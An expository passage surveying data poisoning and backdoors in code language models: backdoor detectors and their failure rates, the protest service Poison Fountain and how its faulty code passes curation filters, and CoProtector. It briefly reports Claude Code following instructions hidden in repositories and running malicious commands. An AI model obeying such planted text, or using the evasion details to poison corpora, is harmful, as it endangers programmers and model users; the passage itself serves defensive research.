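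*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fraudsters had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites programmers use. The real trading platform had no official service of this kind, so the fraudulent one closely matched the request. The paper treats the case as an example of a model absorbing malicious content in training.

That is plausible but unproven. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, one of the models OpenAI offered at the time. If that model wrote the program from memory, the fraudulent address must have been online more than a year before the loss. It is also unclear whether the fraudsters meant to change what a model learned, which they must have for this to be data poisoning. Their pages could deceive human programmers directly, so they had a reason to post them even if no AI company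 ever collected them.

To see whether the case was isolated, the researchers took pages from known scam sites and had language models write programming requests based on them. Four models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then wrote programs for these requests. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a web address that security services classed as malicious. The requests were designed to lead to scam pages, and some named a scam site, so this is not the rate in everyday use.

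Chen and colleagues then selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious addresses. Seven newer models, released in 2025, produced malicious addresses for between 12.9% and 47.3% of these requests. The researchers describe this as a stress test and warn against reading the results as normal failure rates.

The models also produced scam sites missing from the databases the researchers had started with, which is the best evidence that the addresses came from training data. One database's maintainers confirmed 62 of these sites and added them to its blocklist. Scam content has therefore probably reached several commercial models through their training data, but there is no proof that anyone put it there to poison them. A filter that checked addresses against such blocklists could remove some of this content without determining whether it was put there for that purpose.

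Malware in software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download for use in their own programs, is a separate problem. A malicious package can harm whoever installs it even if no model ever trained on it. Models can add to the danger by recommending packages that do not exist, since a criminal could later publish malware under the same name.

It can be hard to tell whether a model invented a package name or learned it from training data. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* describes a package that ChatGPT recommended. A search found the name only once, in a public GitHub repository. ChatGPT might have learned it there, but Trend Micro could not confirm this without knowing what was in the training data.

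Coding assistants can also pick up malicious instructions while they work. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN researchers hid instructions in GitHub repositories that otherwise looked clean. Anthropic's Claude Code followed them and ran malicious commands on the programmer's computer. The attack required no change to the model, so removing poison from its training data would not have prevented it.

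## Detectors built to find backdoors in code

StarCoder2's pipeline has no step for finding backdoors, but researchers have built separate detectors. Most rely on the fact that an attacker usually has to repeat a trigger across many training samples (individual examples, such as a function with a label or description). Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for the effect of that repetition inside a trained model. KillBadCode, DetBadCode and DePA look for triggers in the text of the code. CodeScan, a newer tool, tests the finished model's output instead of the training data.

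### Poison that stands apart inside a model

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before producing an answer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two detection methods borrowed from image recognition, assume that poisoned samples have unusual representations because the model bases its answer on the trigger rather than on the code features it uses for clean samples.

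To look for *spectral signatures*, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the representation R(x) of each sample x. They subtract the average representation, R̄, and find the direction v in which the samples vary most. Each sample then gets an outlier score:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The samples farthest from the average in that direction score highest, and the defender deletes them, usually removing 1.5 times as many samples as they expect to be poisoned. Researchers who adapted the method to code found that it worked better with about ten directions than with one, possibly because code varies in more ways than images do.

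*Activation clustering* also starts with a model trained on the suspect data. The defender records the activations of the model's last hidden layer for every sample, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and uses them to sort the samples into two groups. If one group is unusually small, the defender treats it as the poison.

Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures did well in tests by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*. They tried five attacks on each of four datasets, used for training small models to spot defects, recognise code that does the same thing, search for code and repair bugs. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training samples. On average across the 20 tests, activation clustering found 30% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking samples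 at random. Spectral signatures found 9% and wrongly flagged 7%. Results varied widely, and activation clustering caught over 98% of the poison in two of the bug repair tests.

Poor settings may explain some of these failures. In *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Python functions and tested three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tried 28 versions of spectral signatures against each of the nine attacks. Each time, they deleted the suspicious samples, retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked. They found that the usual settings were not the best for six of the nine attacks, and that the best settings lowered the success rate of those six by an average of 42 percentage points. One attack always worked under the usual settings but only 4% of the time under the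 best ones.

A defender would struggle to find those settings in practice. The method worked best with 15 or more directions when 1% of the samples were poisoned, but with three or fewer at higher rates, and a defender does not know the rate. Recall also predicted the defence's success poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. A defender could not calculate recall or the clean share without already knowing which samples were poisoned. Le and colleagues also deleted 10% or 15% of the data each time, so when only 1% was poisoned, at least 90% of the deleted samples must have been clean.

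Some poison has no trigger at all, which removes the feature that both methods depend on. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested this with 1,200 training samples that paired a description of a task with Python code. The poisoned samples kept the description but had insecure code in place of secure code that did the same job. Improta reported the results as *F1 scores*, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned) and run from 0 to 1:

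F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Spectral signatures scored at most 0.19 with 5% of the samples poisoned and 0.34 with 20% poisoned. Activation clustering peaked at 0.40. Some versions were unreliable even without any poison, and one flagged 61% of a clean dataset.

Semgrep, an ordinary security scanner that compares code with known insecure patterns, did better than either. At the 5% rate, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, for a score of 0.40. At 20%, it scored 0.70. Semgrep had an advantage because all the poison was insecure code, which its rules describe. The faulty late-books function has no security hole, so this kind of scanner would have no basis for flagging it.

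Spectral signatures and activation clustering also offer no obvious way to find bad files whose flaws differ from one file to the next. Thousands of unrelated bugs share no trigger, so there is little reason for their representations to line up in one direction or form one small group. Junk files made from a single template might stand out, but so might any group of similar ordinary files.

### Triggers that make code less predictable

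Programmers write repetitive code, and even a simple language model can often predict the next token. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model does at this. For a piece of code with N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Researchers call code with low perplexity "natural".

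One odd token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short line. Suppose a model gives a line's four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The perplexity is about 2.8. Adding a fifth token with a probability of 1/1,000 raises it to about 9.1.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a detector called KillBadCode. It assumes that a trigger makes code less predictable and that the same trigger tokens recur across the dataset. The defender first trains a very simple model to predict each token from the three before it, using about 2,000 pieces of clean code. The program then deletes one token at a time from the suspect data and records how much more predictable the rest becomes. It adds up the improvements for each distinct token across the dataset, treats the ten with the highest totals as likely triggers, and removes every sample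 that contains one.

The totals matter because an unusual but innocent name can look more suspicious than the trigger in any single function. The trigger ends up with a higher total because it appears repeatedly. ONION, an older method designed for ordinary text, scores each sample separately. In the 20 tests by Yuan and colleagues, a version adapted to code wrongly flagged 71% of the clean samples and found only 32% of the poisoned ones.

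KillBadCode performed worse with a larger language model. In one test with a simple model, it caught all the poison in 20 minutes with a false positive rate of 3.8%. With CodeLlama, which is far larger, it wrongly flagged 93% of the clean samples and took more than 21 hours. The researchers attribute this to the large model drawing on so much context that one strange token barely affects its predictions.

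KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests. Sun and colleagues give its average false positive rate as 8.3%, although the 20 rates listed by Yuan and colleagues average about 6.8%. Even at the lower rate, about 87% of the flagged samples would be clean if 1% of all samples were poisoned, as in the training data for these tests. Yuan and colleagues report precision mostly above 90%, but their figures are consistent with a dataset in which about half the samples are poisoned.

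The same paper introduces DetBadCode, a successor to KillBadCode with two extra checks. One drops a token from the list of suspicious ones unless it appears unusually often with a particular label, such as "not defective", because a backdoor has to link the trigger to the output the attacker wants. The other keeps a sample if the suspicious token is an essential part of its code. In 12 tests, mostly ones where KillBadCode had made more mistakes, these checks lowered the average false positive rate from about 9.8% to 5.3% and still missed no poison. The rate remained at 14.4% for one attack that renamed variables.

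Both detectors need code known to be clean. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the code used to train the simple model, KillBadCode's recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. Switching to a different tokenizer, the program that splits code into tokens, also cut its average recall to 8% in the defect detection tests.

Scattered logic errors do not fit the assumption behind these methods. The wrong comparison operator in the faulty late-books function is common in ordinary code, and a thousand files with different mistakes would not push any one token to the top of the list. KillBadCode might catch junk that repeats the same strange name across files, because that pattern resembles a trigger.

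### Dead code as a trigger

Attackers in published experiments often use dead code as a trigger, so a detector has to distinguish these triggers from the dead code that programmers leave behind.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence that ordinary dead code can be told apart from dead code inserted as a trigger. They compared 20 clean functions containing ordinary dead code with 20 containing triggers. The ordinary dead code lowered the perplexity score by 0.267, while the triggers raised it by 0.150. They suggest that dead code left behind by a programmer fits the surrounding code better. The leftover line in the late-books example would probably fit well, since it doubles a variable the function already uses. But the sample was very small, and someone could plant dead code that suits its context.

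Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, designed DePA specifically to find inserted dead code. It scores whole lines because each line usually does one job, and deleting a single word from a dead line leaves the rest in place. For each line in the program, DePA makes a copy with that line removed. CodeLlama calculates the perplexity of each copy together with a description of the task. A line's score is the average perplexity of the copies that still contain it, and DePA flags the line if the score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the file.

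Suppose a program has five lines. Its perplexity is 5 if any one of the first four is missing but only 3 if the fifth is missing. The fifth line scores 5, since every copy that contains it has a perplexity of 5. Each of the others scores 4.5, the average of 5, 5, 5 and 3. The mean score is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which puts the cut-off at 4.9, so DePA flags only the fifth line.

The researchers tested DePA on four collections of short Python programs, with dead code inserted into 5% of the samples. Its average F1 score was 0.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for four adaptations of ONION. But ONION was a weak baseline. Three of the four adaptations scored 0.09, about the same as flagging every sample, which would give a precision of 5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.095.

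DePA's own F1 score of 0.28 is still low. If it caught every poisoned sample, about 84% of its flags would be wrong. A cut-off of 1.9 standard deviations raised the score to 0.45, but Tsai and colleagues found that value by trying several on their test data. DePA was much better at finding the right lines within a poisoned program, with an accuracy of 85%, against 20% to 41% for the versions of ONION.

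DePA compares each line with the rest of its file, so it is suited to finding a strange line in an otherwise normal program. Its F1 score was even higher when dead code made up 86% of the average program than when there was a single insertion, although it located the lines less accurately. None of these tests involved live code that gives the wrong answer, such as a working line with a faulty comparison, which might not look unusual next to the rest of the file.

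### Testing the finished model

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a detector for people who have no access to the training data and can only send requests to a model and read the replies. The method relies on the assumption that a poisoned model has learned a particular insecure passage so well that, given the passage's first token, it will usually complete the rest even without the trigger.

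To use CodeScan, a defender names a type of vulnerability, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine, and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan adds the same possible next token to all 20, has the model being tested continue from there, and compares the structure of the results, ignoring details such as variable names. It repeats this for other tokens in the vocabulary. Whenever one structure keeps appearing, another language model, GPT-5 mini, checks it for the named vulnerability.

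Comparing structure reduces false alarms and missed attacks. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, looks for repeated wording, so it tends to miss insecure code whose variable names change and can mistake a harmless list of month names for an attack. BAIT wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models, compared with two for CodeScan.

Yan and colleagues evaluated CodeScan on 117 models, including 90 they had fine-tuned on poisoned data. On the 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, its average F1 score across three types of vulnerability was about 0.98. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models in this group, although its precision scores imply that it recovered the wrong code from three of them. In a separate test, it found two of the three versions of the same vulnerability that one model had learned.

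These results depend on the defender naming the right vulnerabilities in advance. A defender who looks only for database attacks would miss a model that had learned to switch off website checks. The scan also misses code that is wrong but not vulnerable, and models that have become worse at programming in general. It runs after the money for training has been spent, and it does not identify the files responsible.

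### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can act as if it had a backdoor even when nobody poisoned its training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call this a *natural backdoor*. They examined 44 combinations of normally trained model, task and target output. For each, they searched for a variable or function name that would push the model towards that wrong output.

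The researchers found that natural backdoors were widespread but varied greatly in strength. In defect detection, the names they found changed 68% of answers from the model UniXcoder but only 6% from CodeT5. When summarising code, the original StarCoder gave the chosen wrong word about 5% of the time. Backdoors that the researchers planted for comparison worked almost every time in defect detection.

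One cause was uneven training data. If a word appears much more often with one label than with others, a model can rely on it as a shortcut. When Chen and colleagues removed the word most closely tied to the target from one of the names they used, the effect became much weaker, while removing other words usually made little difference. Changing settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data also made little difference.

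They then cleaned the training data with existing detectors, retrained the models and tried the same names again. The table shows how often these changed the answer in defect detection:

| Model | No defence | Activation clustering | KillBadCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% | 23.6% | 43.6% |
| CodeT5 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.3% |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% | 28.7% | 62.5% |

Each detector helped with two models and made the third worse. Even the improvements are uncertain, because the researchers had found the names using the original models, and the retrained models may have had different shortcuts. Samples containing these names also stayed mixed with ordinary samples in the model's representations, and spectral signatures and activation clustering work only when the two groups separate.

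Backdoor-like behaviour therefore does not prove poisoning. A defender who traces a shortcut to its source might find only ordinary functions that happen to share a word.

### From small datasets to pretraining corpora

Nearly all of these tests used small, tidy datasets. The largest in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues had about 252,000 training functions, and Improta used 1,200 samples. Some methods may also be too slow for a pretraining corpus. DePA averaged 88 short programs a minute on two graphics cards. Processing the 15.6 billion files in The Stack v3 at that rate would take more than 300 years. Using more machines would shorten this, but real files are often longer than the test programs, which averaged between 8 and 27 lines.

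Raw source files also lack information that several detectors use. DetBadCode's label check and the original form of spectral signatures both need samples sorted into categories, and DePA needs a written description of what each program should do. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also require a model trained on the suspect data, so a developer would have to pretrain one model to clean the data for the next. A small model trained on part of the corpus might be enough, but none of these studies tested that.

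The poison was also far more common than it might be in a real corpus. Researchers tested the data detectors with at least 1% of the samples poisoned, a far larger share than the 250 documents made up in the gibberish experiment. KillBadCode finds a trigger because the trigger's total is higher than those of ordinary tokens. In billions of files, many harmless but unusual names could have higher totals than a trigger that appears in only 250. KillBadCode's recall was steady when Yuan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%, but they did not try lower rates.

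Corpus size matters less for CodeScan because it doesn't scan the corpus. In one set of tests with less poisoned data, it could recover the insecure code even when the attack worked only occasionally. But Yan and colleagues planted all their backdoors during fine-tuning, and nobody has shown whether CodeScan would find one that entered during pretraining and then weakened as the model trained on clean data.

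## Poison Fountain's faulty code and the filters it passed

Backdoor detectors look for triggers, but code meant to make models worse in general does not need one, so the ordinary filters in a curation pipeline are the main defence against it. Zhang and colleagues tested such filters on faulty code from the protest service Poison Fountain and on three published backdoor attacks. Their study is the closest there is to a direct comparison of protest sabotage and malicious poisoning.

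### An anonymous campaign against AI

Poison Fountain launched in early January 2026, according to a Futurism article based on a report in the technology news site The Register. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. The project's website endorses the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Its anonymous founders write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

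Someone involved in the project told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. Futurism names neither the source nor the companies and gives no other evidence for the claim. If it is true, the people supplying the poison may know a lot about how companies filter their data. The source also called Poison Fountain a weapon and said nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide.

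The founders' stated reason is fear of AI itself, rather than anger about unlicensed training. The project is still protest sabotage, because they object to AI development and want to make models worse in general.

Volunteers who run websites steer AI companies' crawlers towards Poison Fountain's material. The service answers each request with newly generated text or code. According to The Register's source, the code contains logic errors and other bugs that can damage a model trained on it.

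Volunteers help spread the material, but it all comes from one service run by its developer. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer opened a Reddit community for the project in February 2026 and announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. Each version took effect without any work by the volunteers. The developer also wrote more than half of the community's posts and almost a quarter of its comments.

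Other protesters use *crawler tarpits*, which serve an endless series of generated pages to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues compared a tarpit called Iocaine with an ordinary website that had similar pages. Their crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. In the tarpit, the crawler reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still waiting. The tarpits they studied produce meaningless text rather than faulty code, so they matter less for code corpora, but their pages can still end up in training data.

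### Data poisoning on Reddit

To find out how often people discuss such tactics, Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from November 2022 to June 2026. Four communities were about AI in general, and the other 21 existed to support, oppose or debate it. A keyword search found 23,913 posts, and a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified 3,312 of them as describing an action against AI. Of these, 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning.

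A post counted as an "action" if its author proposed, announced, asked about or discussed a tactic in some depth, so the figure does not mean that 151 people poisoned anything. GPT-5.4-mini's decisions about which posts counted agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 378 posts.

The 4.6% figure also depends on what the researchers counted as data poisoning. They put most posts about the artists' tool Nightshade under "image cloaking", even though the tool works by poisoning training data. Nightshade came up in 465 posts and Poison Fountain in 64. But the keyword search also missed many actions that involved no named tool. For example, it found only an estimated 9% of posts about opting out of AI training. Poisoning like Poison Fountain's may therefore make up less than 4.6% of all the actions people discussed.

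Of the 151 posts in the discussion, 59 came from Poison Fountain's own forum and the other 92 came from 12 communities.

People on Reddit also disagreed about whether the tactic works. Zhang and colleagues read 43 threads containing testable claims about the output of poisoning tools and tarpits. In 11 threads, someone asserted that the output would get through training-data filters, while in 16, someone expected the filters to remove it.

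### Faults in two-thirds of the code

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They classed 1,003 as code and 968 as text, and left out 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They then drew a random sample of 164 code documents and 158 text documents to check by hand.

Three members of the team read every document in the sample and looked for nonexistent APIs, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic. By majority verdict, 109 of the 164 code documents (66.5%) had at least one of these defects. Misused APIs appeared in 57.9% of the code documents and broken logic in 56.7%, so nearly half must have had both.

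One of the faulty files saves a record with an optional list. If the list is there, the program writes that it is empty, and if the list is missing, the program tries to save it. Someone has swapped the two branches, but the file is valid code and every function it calls is real. As with the wrong comparison in the late-books function, a reader can find the mistake only by working out what the program should do.

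The three annotators agreed closely on which documents were defective, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Because they reviewed only 164 code documents, the true defect rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 73%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not audit ordinary GitHub code the same way. Programmers make these mistakes too, and there is no rate for their code to compare with the 66.5%. The annotators also saw only Poison Fountain's output, which may have made them more likely to find defects.

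The annotators found no defect in about a third of the code. Those files either work or have faults too subtle for a careful reader to notice.

A whole code corpus is too large to check by hand, so Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to judge the same documents as the human annotators, using the same criteria. The best model matched the human verdict on 80% of the 322 documents, but a program that called every document defective would have matched it on 68%. GPT-5.4-mini reported a defect rate of 64.6%, close to the human figure of 68.0% for code and text together, but it often flagged different documents. All six models found broken logic and misused APIs less often than the human annotators did. A more capable model might do better, but a developer would have to run it on billions of files.

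The faults also shared no feature that a program could search for. Each fault the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, and the material that did recur, such as real function names and licence notices, was harmless. Detectors like KillBadCode, which depend on repeated tokens, would therefore find little, although Zhang and colleagues did not run any on this code.

### Poison Fountain in StarCoder2's pipeline

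The researchers then ran all 1,003 code documents through their reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. For comparison, they used 2,000 unfiltered source files in eight programming languages from 104 GitHub repositories. The repositories had between 5 and 500 stars, so the sample was not limited to popular projects. The researchers also tested 2,000 files that BigCode had already curated, from its original code corpus, The Stack.

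The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, 95.0% of the GitHub code and 95.3% of the files from The Stack. As a poison detector, it had a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0% on the GitHub code, which is little better than removing files at random. The 1.4-point difference between Poison Fountain and GitHub could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. If one file in a hundred came from Poison Fountain, almost 99% of the files the pipeline removed would be ordinary code.

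The filters also did little to select the better files within Poison Fountain's output. Of the audited code documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering.

The faulty code passed because it has the form of ordinary code. A parser, which checks whether a file follows the grammar of its programming language, accepted 99.7% of it, about the same as for real code. Poison Fountain's files were longer than those in The Stack, with a median of 130 lines and four functions, against 66 lines and two functions. These differences don't break filter rules about line length or the share of characters that are letters. Near-deduplication had few near-copies to remove because the service writes a new response each time.

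Simple checks on the content did no better. The table compares how often each check flagged Poison Fountain's code and ordinary code:

| Check | Poison Fountain code flagged | Ordinary code flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reproduced StarCoder2 pipeline | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Imports that cannot be found | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Standard-library names that do not exist | 3.4% | 3.8% |

In the first row, ordinary code means the GitHub sample. The comparison for imports uses The Stack. The last row covers only Python files that use the standard library, the set of functions that comes with the language.

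Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify imported APIs, program behaviour and factual claims. Their results suggest that a simple import check would do more harm than good against Poison Fountain, since it flagged real code more than three times as often as Poison Fountain's code. Real files may fail because they rely on other files in the same project, which the check did not have access to.

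A wider search for invented names would throw away even more good code. When the researchers checked one half of The Stack against a list of names from the other half, their program wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as invented. Programmers make up new names all the time, so a name's absence from a reference list is very weak evidence that someone planted it.

A unit test could expose the swapped branches, but only if the file runs without the rest of its project.

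The reproduction left out BigCode's licence check, opt-outs and malware scan. Zhang and colleagues list only near-deduplication and rules about form. The malware scan would probably have made little difference, but a licence check might have removed some of the code, depending on where it appeared and its licence.

Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, whereas StarCoder2's source code came from GitHub repositories, so the 93.6% describes what would happen if someone uploaded the code there. *Slopinator*, a protest tool from May 2026, fills GitHub repositories with poisoned code. Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate it, because they would have had to create accounts and upload public repositories.

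### Text that looks like documentation

Poison Fountain also serves text, most of it written like technical documentation. This matters for code models because developers train them on documentation as well as programs. Annotators found defects in 69.6% of the sample, a rate similar to the code's, but the filters treated the text very differently.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines behind three large datasets of web pages: FineWeb, DCLM and the older C4. They also tested unfiltered web pages and real documentation from seven open-source projects. The table shows the share of each that survived:

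| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain seems to pass the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages do, but this is mostly because of language. Only 28.1% of the unfiltered web pages were in English, and the pipelines drop the rest. Among the pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4.

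FineWeb removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed 99.7% of the genuine documentation used for comparison. One rule about the characters in words accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text, and genuine documentation broke that rule even more often. The rule filters text by style and does not check for errors, so the 87% removal rate is not evidence of a successful defence. Of the 27 audited text documents that FineWeb kept, 23 were defective.

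DCLM's low survival rate for Poison Fountain, in the first row of the table, is weak evidence that the filter detects poison. DCLM also rejected almost all of the genuine documentation and kept only 1.2% of pages that had already passed FineWeb's own curation.

The quality classifiers, tested separately from the rest of their pipelines, rated the faulty text higher than real web pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 out of 5, compared with 1.14 for pages from FineWeb. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the text above the cut-off for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The text may have scored higher partly because it resembles documentation.

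Zhang and colleagues did not test classifiers designed for source code, such as those behind Stack-Edu and Seed-Coder. These might detect some of the broken logic but also score tidy presentation highly.

### Three published backdoors

Poison Fountain's makers have not shown that their material changes a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with poison from three published attacks with a demonstrated effect. One was TrojanPuzzle, which teaches a model to suggest insecure code. Another used film reviews to make a classifier misjudge any review containing a rare word. The third poisoned the human feedback used to train a chatbot so that the chatbot would obey harmful requests when a trigger was present.

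Each poisoned document had a clean original, and the researchers compared how often the two survived. The code went through the StarCoder2 pipeline and the text went through the other three. A negative number in the table means that the pipeline removed more of the poison than of the clean material:

| Poison | Compared with | Difference in survival (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Poison Fountain code | Unfiltered GitHub code | −1.4 |
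| TrojanPuzzle | Its clean originals | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| Film reviews | Their clean originals | 0.0 |
| Chatbot feedback | Its clean originals | −5.9 to +6.4 |

The code pipeline was almost equally bad at detecting protest sabotage and a backdoor attack, TrojanPuzzle. Each of the three versions of TrojanPuzzle had only 60 pairs, so the largest difference, 3.3 percentage points, amounts to two files.

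A standard set of rules for web text, which checks features such as length and common words, accepted TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points more often than the clean ones. The insertions had made short files longer. In the chatbot data, the attack had replaced brief refusals with full, fluent answers, which also passed the rules slightly more often. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the harmful answers almost the same average score as the refusals, 0.93 against 0.95.

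One filter, based on perplexity, did react to a trigger. It flagged some of the film reviews because a rare word looked out of place in them, and this lowered their survival by 3.4 points. None of the three text pipelines includes such a filter, and it would not help against Poison Fountain. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would remove real web pages first.

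For code, the study has no equivalent example. All the files in the comparison went through general quality filters that were not designed to find poison. Zhang and colleagues did not run a backdoor detector on Poison Fountain's code or test the program behaviour of TrojanPuzzle's. The two code results also have different baselines. TrojanPuzzle's files are compared with their originals and differ only in what the attacker changed, while Poison Fountain's files are compared with a GitHub sample of different programs.

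### What reached public archives

Poisoned files can affect a model only if someone collects them. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. They gathered 173 web addresses from Reddit that might have served poison or tarpit pages. Eight of these were public sites that community members had described as serving generated content. They then downloaded every archived page from those eight sites.

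Three of the eight had tool output in the archive. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from them: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. Ten of the Poison Fountain documents were code, and all ten passed the reproduced StarCoder2 pipeline. This fits the earlier result, but with so few files the true survival rate could be as low as 72%.

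The tools' developers ran all three of these sites. About a quarter of the 45 Reddit threads on Poison Fountain included a claim that someone had deployed it, but the researchers identified only one independent site among the eight, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The study therefore provides no evidence that volunteers' websites got any of Poison Fountain's code into the archive.

The real total is probably higher. The researchers could only check sites they knew about, and they could not search for copies elsewhere because each response is different. They also found 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which they left out of the 564 because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. Companies' private crawlers may have collected more or blocked these sites.

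An archived page doesn't always get into a training dataset. The released version of FineWeb uses crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three sites only Nepenthes could have contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues scanned two of the relevant crawls, which held 36 archived Nepenthes pages and more than 443 million FineWeb documents. They found one Nepenthes page in the dataset, and its timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second. This is close to the number they had predicted using their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, which is some evidence that the reproduction behaves like the original.

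The page was nonsense in fluent English, and it is the only output from these tools that the researchers traced to a released pretraining dataset. They have no such evidence for faulty code. The share of text that survives filtering can also change quickly. In a test on tarpit text, a trivial formatting change raised the share that passed FineWeb's pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

### Survival and damage

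The 93.6% survival rate does not show that Poison Fountain damages models, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the code they collected. They acknowledge that their only evidence of an effect comes from published attacks. They suggest that the service might affect a model because 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. But that result depended on a rare trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's faults are scattered, and working code elsewhere in the corpus would counteract them.

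This protection would be weaker for an obscure software library, since a corpus might hold only a few correct examples of its use. Many different mistakes of the same general kind might also have a combined effect. This study did not test either possibility on Poison Fountain's code.

Two kinds of poison can therefore pass the same filters at similar rates but do very different amounts of harm. Poison Fountain's effect on a model is unknown, unlike TrojanPuzzle's.

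## CoProtector and sabotage that announces itself

Researchers have measured how an earlier kind of protest sabotage affects models. *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to propose protecting open-source code by poisoning it. Its tool adds faulty code to a programmer's repository, along with a visible notice that the repository is poisoned. A crawler that respects the notice skips the repository.

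### A notice backed by poison

CoProtector was a response to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on billions of lines of public code regardless of licence. Copilot sometimes reproduced code verbatim from copyleft-licensed projects. Sun and colleagues also worried about code that its owners know to be buggy or unfinished. Some owners put a warning in a README file, but the programs that collect training data can easily miss it.

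CoProtector argues that AI companies would ignore a notice on its own, because ignoring it would do them no harm and leave no trace. It therefore adds two kinds of poison, and owners can use either or both. Untargeted poison makes a model trained on the repository worse. A watermark, which is a form of targeted poison, lets the owner show later that a model was trained on the repository.

The tool puts the poison in separate files with random names, so it doesn't have to change the project's own code. It also adds a small file that crawlers can check and a README warning that advises people not to read or run files with irrational names. That warning might also help a crawler find the poison. Without such notices, Sun and colleagues wrote, poisoned repositories would become "an immoral malicious attack on all the code models".

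Like the opt-out from The Stack, the notice lets owners refuse, and they can do so without contacting the makers of each dataset. But it works only if crawlers look for it, and BigCode's documented checks for StarCoder2 do not include a search for the notice. A poisoned file also loses its warning if another programmer copies it into a different project, because the notice stays in the original project.

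### Bluff repositories

CoProtector puts the same notice on three types of repository:

| Type | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | An ordinary project with some poison | To protect the owner's code |
| Intensive | Nothing but poison | To raise the total amount of poison, especially while few owners take part |
| Bluff | An ordinary project with no poison | To deter crawlers without adding poison, and to hide which repositories have it |

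The owner of a bluff repository gives up the chance to prove misuse later, because there is no watermark to test for.

The notice expresses the owner's wishes equally well on all three, but it is much weaker as evidence of poison. Suppose 100 repositories of equal size carry the notice, and 60 of them are bluffs. A developer who used the notice to detect poison would have a false discovery rate of 60% by repository. The rate by file would be higher still, because the protected projects also contain plenty of working code.

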